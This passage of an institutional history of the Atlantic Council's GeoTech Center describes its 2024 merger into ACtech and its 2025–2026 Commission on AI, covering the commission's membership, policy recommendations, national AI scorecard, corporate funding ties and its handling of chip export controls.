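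Whitman was still senior director in February 2023, when he spoke at the World Government Summit in Dubai. By March 2024 Raul Brens Jr. was acting senior director, and Whitman later became a senior advisor at the Council. Brens had trained as a geochemist, worked as a US diplomat on nuclear nonproliferation and advised the chief scientist at the Department of Agriculture. His Atlantic Council profile now gives his title as director.

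### The merger into ACtech

On 21 May 2024 the Council brought its technology work together as the Atlantic Council Technology Programs, or ACtech. The group has five units:

- the GeoTech Center;
- the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which investigates online disinformation;
- the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, on cybersecurity;
- the Democracy + Tech Initiative, on how technology affects open societies;
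- the Capacity Building Initiative, a new unit for training.

The center kept its name, subject and director but lost some of its independence. Graham Brookie, a former Obama White House adviser who had built up DFRLab, took charge of coordinating all the Council's technology work. AI Connect moved under the Capacity Building Initiative, led by Safa Shahwan Edwards, which also included a student cybersecurity competition and DFRLab's courses for online investigators. The move may have been mainly administrative at first, because the center's name stayed on the AI Connect webinars until they ended that November.

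By December 2025 ACtech also had a senior director, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, who oversaw all five units, according to DFRLab's *Tess deBlanc-Knowles*. She had directed research at the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, and had then worked on AI policy at the White House and the National Science Foundation. As vice president, Graham Brookie also oversees all five units, according to DFRLab's *Graham Brookie*. Brens therefore probably reports to deBlanc-Knowles, and she to Brookie, whereas Whitman had led a separate center.

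There is a good case for the merger, because disinformation, cybersecurity and AI overlap a great deal, and five small teams might otherwise duplicate one another's work or compete for the same funders. However, the center's own results are now harder to assess. It had its own chapter in the annual report on 2021, but the report on 2025 names it only in the ACtech entry, which gives totals for the whole group. In November 2026 the Atlantic Council still listed the center among the five units and was publishing new articles in its commentary series.

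### Generative AI and regulation

The center's publications from these years are a better guide to its views than the AI Connect sessions, because the Council noted on its session summaries that speakers did not necessarily speak for it. Most of the publications discuss how to spread the benefits of AI and manage its risks, and they show little support for strict limits on the technology.

The joint commentary on the State Department's International Cyberspace and Digital Policy Strategy came out on 13 May 2024, a week after the strategy and eight days before the Council announced ACtech. Brens, Brookie, Shahwan Edwards and four colleagues annotated the government's text, according to DFRLab's *Atlantic Council Technology Programs*. The strategy centered on "digital solidarity", the idea that the United States should work with partner countries on technology and help them build up their own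 skills and defenses. AI Connect was an example of such help, funded by the State Department bureau that led work on the strategy. The commentators therefore had first-hand knowledge of the policy, but the Council also stood to gain if the department did more of this work.

Later that month Caroline Thompson, an assistant director at the center who also worked on AI Connect, published the report *Generational AI*. According to the Atlantic Council, the report argues for including older adults in the design of AI policy and recommends ways to give them more benefit from the technology and more control over it. This applies the OECD's principle of inclusive growth to a group that technology policy often overlooks. Older people also need protection, because generative tools that can help them fill in forms can also help fraudsters imitate a grandchild's voice.

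The center also returned to data with a public event, *Data strategies for an AI-powered government*, where it released findings on data for AI in government. It held another event on digital twins, which the Atlantic Council describes as computer models of real equipment or buildings that agencies can use to test changes before making them. The center's focus had shifted from who should control people's data, its main question in 2020, to how agencies could use the data they already held. An AI system is of little help to an agency whose records are incomplete or stored in databases that cannot exchange information, but making records easier to combine also raises again the privacy problem that the first commission had described.

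Justin Sherman addressed the risks in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a September 2025 issue brief that accompanies the Atlantic Council's *Truth and trust in the AI supply chain*. He argued that policymakers should treat the data that AI uses and generates as a chain, "not a snapshot". A rule covering only training data, for instance, would miss confidential documents that employees later paste into a chatbot. The panel at the related event included a network equipment executive and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies.

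The Council's writers looked to cooperation among governments to regulate AI across borders. In July 2024 Courtney Lang proposed three objectives for a new network of national AI safety institutes. Ten countries and the European Union had agreed in South Korea that May to form the network. A week before her article, the center and Amazon Web Services held a conference in Washington on an "allied approach" to responsible AI. Its panels covered the use of AI in diplomacy and the balance between innovation and ideals, according to the Atlantic Council, whose president, Frederick Kempe, told the audience that geopolitical conflict had reached an "inflection point" just as technology was changing rapidly.

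## The Commission on AI and the question of corporate funding, 2025–2026

About eighteen months after the merger, the center began work on a second commission, the GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Council launched it on 5 November 2025 and published its report on 1 June 2026 under a shorter name, the Commission on AI. This commission dealt only with AI and how the United States could stay ahead in it, while the first had covered subjects from global health to space.

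### The commissioners

The co-chairs were Ron Ash, chief executive of Accenture Federal Services, and Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director who runs the Paladin Global Institute and sits on the Council's board. Graham Brookie, the head of ACtech, was executive director. Four members of Congress again served as honorary co-chairs: the Republicans Todd Young and Jay Obernolte and the Democrats John Hickenlooper and Suzan DelBene. DelBene had also been an honorary co-chair of the first commission.

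The Atlantic Council's launch announcement (2025) named eighteen other commissioners, thirteen of whom worked for technology or industrial companies. These companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which develop AI models; NVIDIA and AMD, which design the chips; and Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power. Nobody from OpenAI was on the list. Six of the thirteen had public policy, government affairs or external affairs in their job titles, so they already dealt with governments on their company's behalf.

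The other five were Frederick Kempe, the Council's president; John Goodman, who had co-chaired the first commission and was now on the Council's board; a partner at the law firm Skadden; a consultant; and Nabiha Syed of the Mozilla Foundation. Syed was the only commissioner who worked mainly for a nonprofit other than the Council. In a column for the Atlantic Council on the day of publication, Kempe wrote that the members came from government, academia and industry, but none of them worked at a university. He added that their companies were worth nearly $18 trillion, about a quarter of the US stock market. The commission therefore knew a great deal about chips and data centers, but most of its members' employers stood to gain or lose from what it recommended.

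Atlantic Council staff and contributors wrote *The GeoTech Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. The report says that commissioners and their organizations do not necessarily endorse its findings, so it is impossible to tell which of them agreed with which findings.

### What the commission recommended

The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026) covers six domains. The commission thought weakness in one would hold back the others, since a new data center is of little use without electricity or people to run it.

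| Domain | A problem the commission identified | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | Federal funding for AI research has stayed at about $3.3 billion a year | Raise non-defense funding to $32 billion; pay for shared computing |
| Talent | A $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions deters skilled workers | Create a visa for AI specialists; offer scholarships in return for federal service |
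| Governance | States are passing differing AI laws and there is no general federal one | Set federal standards; reform how agencies buy AI |
| Supply chain | A few companies make most advanced chips, and US cybersecurity agencies are weaker | Subsidize chip packaging; rebuild the agencies; "calibrate" export controls |
| Energy | The United States added 55 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and China 543 | Speed up permits; build transmission lines |
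| Allies and partners | Other countries fear depending on American technology | Build an allied AI stack with shared standards |

The commissioners called their recommendations "directional rather than prescriptive", and many lack a budget or a deadline. The research target is an exception. The commission proposed doubling the research budget every year until it reaches $32 billion, which would be a roughly tenfold increase in about four years.

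Federal spending has fallen far behind such plans, as with the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives university researchers and small businesses access to computing power, data and software. In *AI innovation*, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026) explain that an academic with any access to AI chips typically has between one and eight, while a researcher in industry may have thousands. A task force set up by Congress recommended $2.6 billion for NAIRR over six years, or about $433 million a year. It receives about $30 million a year, 7 percent of that amount.

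Thirteen federal agencies and 28 private contributors have supplied resources to the program, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, so the gap in computing power is probably smaller than the gap in money. But donated computing depends on the donors, and the commission wanted federal funding that would outlast changes of government. The commission said NAIRR should be "adequately resourced" but did not say whether it should get the full $2.6 billion.

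The commission asked for a federal AI governance framework of mandatory and voluntary standards. It would sort AI systems into tiers by risk, have developers disclose more about them, and require serious incidents to be reported. A program that drafts meeting notes, for instance, might face almost no requirements, while one that helps decide who receives disability benefits would need testing and records. Federal agencies had reported 3,611 uses of AI by April 2026, including 445 "high-impact" ones, according to *Governance of AI* (Felt and Pan, 2026).

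The commission did not define the tiers, name an enforcer or propose penalties. It warned that a badly designed federal law could override state protections for civil rights and safety, but did not say which state laws a good one should leave in place. The first commission had been similarly vague about privacy.

The commission looked to NIST for safety testing. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already carried out more than forty evaluations of frontier models, the most capable models at the time. The commission wanted NIST to lead on international standards and the government to fund better tests. It defended this on largely practical grounds, arguing that a serious failure could set the industry back by years. It did not propose giving NIST the power to stop a company from releasing a model that failed.

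### Adoption and public trust

The commission's clearest disagreement with much of the American debate was about what it means to lead in AI. It thought Washington and Silicon Valley focused too much on the next frontier model and too little on whether hospitals, factories and schools used existing models. China aims to have AI in use across 70 percent of its economy by 2027. In the United States, 38 percent of businesses in the information sector used AI, but only 13 percent in manufacturing and 8 percent in transportation.

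Tess deBlanc-Knowles, one of the report's editors, held this view from the start. Six days after the commission's launch, Kempe (2025) quoted her in *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* on China's emphasis on application.

The commission believed that public distrust would slow adoption. In surveys it cited, 38 percent of Americans were excited about AI products, compared with around 80 percent of people in China, Indonesia and Thailand. Sixty percent of Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully. But the commission's evidence also shows that people use technology they dislike. More than half of Americans aged 14 to 29 used AI daily or weekly, even as they became less hopeful and angrier about it. Distrust may be a bigger obstacle to projects that need public consent, such as new data centers. Kempe described thousands of people marching in Salt Lake City against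 a planned 40,000-acre data center in Utah.

In response to such opposition, the commission wanted data centers to pay the full cost of any infrastructure built solely for them, which would address a real complaint about electricity bills. But it called worries about water "largely overhyped" and recommended public education campaigns comparing data centers' water use with that of farms and golf courses. The comparison is fair nationally, but it will not reassure residents of a dry county whose own supply is at stake, a problem the commission acknowledged.

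### Does a lead buy time?

The commission still supported the race for better models, mainly because of cybersecurity. Recent American models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find software weaknesses that attackers could exploit. The commission argued that if American companies developed such abilities first, they would be "buying time" for the government, power companies, banks and allies to use them to find and repair their own weaknesses before an adversary had the same tools.

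This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but it depends on their using the time well. The commission wrote in its supply-chain chapter that the government had dissolved the board that investigated major cyberattacks, that the national database of software flaws had a backlog, and that the main civilian cybersecurity agency had funding problems. The time is also limited. In a report on competition between the two countries, JPMorganChase expects China to develop comparable technology.

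Racing may also make AI more dangerous. If both countries believe that second place would be a disaster, they have reason to hurry and cut back on testing. The co-chairs counted about eighteen new frontier models during the commission's eight months, roughly one every two weeks. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), published by the Bennett School of Public Policy four weeks after the report, collects essays from diplomacy, civil rights, national security and other fields that question whether AI is a zero-sum contest. Kempe shared some of this concern, complaining in an April column for the Atlantic Council that markets were rewarding speed and scale "but not international coordination".

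Supporters of an American lead can reply that China would not slow down just because the United States did, which is probably right. They can also argue that only a country well ahead can delay a risky model without losing its lead. But a lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it for caution, and the commission did not say when a company should hold a model back. It also reported that the American lead was shrinking.

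The commission also gave little attention to the possibility of an agreement with China. It cited the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for uniting allies against Chinese influence. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated that treaty with each other and signed it on the same day, so it is a better precedent for making rules with a rival.

### The allied AI stack

The Trump administration wants to export an American AI "stack", which is everything an AI service needs, from minerals and chips to data centers, models and applications. Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, thought this would deter allies, because a government that buys every layer from the United States may fear that Washington could use a "kill switch" in a diplomatic dispute.

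Scott and Pan proposed an AI stack that the United States and its allies would supply together. For example, a European health ministry might run a French model on American chips with South Korean memory, under safety standards all three countries had helped write. The United States would benefit too, because its weak points include chip manufacturing, advanced memory, critical minerals and open-source models. They also wanted AI attachés at important embassies and wanted American and British evaluators to share their test results with other countries.

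The proposal is more realistic about allies than a plan for a purely American stack would be, but the United States could still cut off any system that needs American chips or cloud services, even if other parts come from elsewhere. Scott and Pan recommended contingency plans, better assurances, and messages stressing American reliability. Allies would probably find a binding contract or a spare supplier more convincing than the messages.

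Other countries may also have different goals for AI. The center discussed this before the commission began, in Trisha Ray's brief on "sovereign AI", which the Atlantic Council's *GeoTech Cues* lists for April 2025. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment two weeks after the commission reported. It treats understanding these goals as essential to any lasting American strategy, and describes the period in which the United States can shape the spread of AI as narrow and probably shrinking.

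### A national AI scorecard

The commission's other large proposal was a national AI scorecard, a set of indicators for public trust and each of the six domains. Agencies and universities already publish much of the data, but separately and with different definitions. To find out whether the country was gaining on China, a president would have to piece together business surveys, lists of federal AI projects and records of power plants waiting to connect to the grid.

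The scorecard would separate early warnings (too few trained teachers, poor access to shared computing and long waits for grid connections) from later results (productivity, wider adoption and public backlash). The commission also wanted to track how much power capacity there is, where it is and how fast it grows, as well as how long government agencies take to buy AI and put it to use.

The scorecard's indicators would be hard to interpret together. If adoption rises while trust falls, the United States could be winning or heading for a backlash. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, published a framework for assessing AI competitiveness eleven days before the commission reported. Under that framework, analysts would first choose an outcome, such as influence over global technical standards, and then pick indicators for it, which makes them less likely to collect figures simply because they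 are available. The scorecard would still be useful for spotting trends. It is the closest the center has come to the measurement Bray promised in 2020, though it would measure the country's position more than the good that technology does.

### After the report

The launch on 1 June showed that the center could still attract senior people. The speakers at the Atlantic Council's *How the US and allies can win the AI era* (2026) included Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, Senators Young and Hickenlooper, and the European Union's ambassador to Washington.

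There is no clear sign yet that the report has changed a policy. CAISI has published evaluations of Chinese models, as the commission recommended, but the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had already called for them in July 2025. According to the Wilson Center, the public record doesn't show how agencies use the results. The commission also wanted the government to learn about dangerous new capabilities earlier. A presidential order that June called for voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release, Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). But Kempe mentioned the order's delay in his column the day the report came out, so the order was already in preparation by then.

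If Congress establishes NAIRR in law, that will be equally weak evidence of the commission's influence, because its co-chairs, Young and Obernolte, had backed bills to do so since 2023. The first commission also often repeated its co-chairs' ideas. By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither a NAIRR bill nor the federal framework.

### Who pays for the work

Companies have helped fund the center since it opened. Its founding partners were Accenture, the Swiss security-ink maker SICPA, the Rockefeller Foundation and Carnegie Mellon University. Amazon Web Services has also supported the center and joined Accenture in funding the first commission. Each of the two companies had people on both commissions.

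Neither the launch announcement nor the report names any sponsors of the Commission on AI, so it is uncertain whether the commissioners' employers paid for it. The Council's Intellectual Independence Policy requires all donors to agree that the Council controls the content and conclusions of its work. Staff could cite this sensible rule if a sponsor objected to a paragraph, but it doesn't settle who chooses the subjects or the members of a commission. A company may care more about those choices than about the wording.

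Some of the ties are through the Council's board. The list of directors printed in the report, dated March 2025, includes Goodman and Teresa Carlson, the co-chairs of the first commission; Walden; Rajiv Shah, president of the Rockefeller Foundation; and Karan Bhatia, who heads government affairs at Google. Some of the people overseeing the Council therefore have interests in the subjects the center studies. A large think tank needs well-connected directors, and their presence does not show that any of them interfered with the center's work.

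Most outside criticism has concerned the Council as a whole. In 2014, while investigating whether foreign governments' donations to think tanks bought influence in Washington, the New York Times reported that the Council had taken money from at least 25 such governments since 2008. In January 2025 the Quincy Institute, which favors a more restrained foreign policy, launched a tracker of think-tank funding. The Council ranked first among leading US think tanks both for money from foreign governments, at more than $20 million since 2019, and for money from Pentagon contractors, at about $10 million. These totals are minimums, because donor lists usually give donations as ranges.

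Each year the Council names its contributors and gives the range each contribution falls in. This is more open than naming nobody, as some think tanks do, but the ranges cover the whole Council. Neither these ranges nor the Quincy figures show how much reached the center.

A closer precedent involves DFRLab, now the center's sister unit in ACtech. Reuters reported in 2018 that a gift to the lab had made Facebook one of the Council's largest donors, while the lab was helping the company investigate disinformation on its platform. Brookie ran the lab then, and a policy director from Meta, Facebook's parent, later sat on the commission he directed. The connection gives the Council good reason to name the commission's sponsors, but it is not evidence that Meta shaped the report.

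### Chip exports as a test case

Export controls are useful for examining corporate influence because the companies on the commission had different interests. NVIDIA and AMD earn money by selling chips abroad. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft buy their chips and want more of them at lower prices. Anthropic has publicly campaigned for tighter controls on sales to China, and NVIDIA has argued against them.

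In December 2025, a month after the commission began, deBlanc-Knowles argued against selling advanced chips to China. Early in 2026, the US government approved licensed sales to China of NVIDIA's H200, a powerful AI chip. The report's supply-chain chapter mentions the decision and the debate over it without taking a side. According to the Atlantic Council, export controls are critical to the American advantage in computing, but should be "calibrated" to hold back adversaries without undermining US companies' commercial viability or alienating allies. This position leaves open which chips China may buy, so almost anyone could accept it, including NVIDIA.

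The energy chapter comes closer to deBlanc-Knowles's position. In it, Joseph Webster and Frank Willey warned that selling advanced chips to adversaries could raise prices for American companies, leaving less money for data centers and the power plants to supply them. The argument works only while chips are scarce, because a manufacturer that could expand freely might use its Chinese revenue to make more chips for everyone. Still, the chapter warned directly about sales that NVIDIA wanted, although an NVIDIA executive sat on the commission.

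The softer language in the supply-chain chapter could reflect pressure from a company. It could equally reflect a different author, Sara Ann Brackett, or ordinary compromise in a group that included both chipmakers and their customers. A draft that changed after a sponsor objected would be much stronger evidence of pressure, but no such draft is public.
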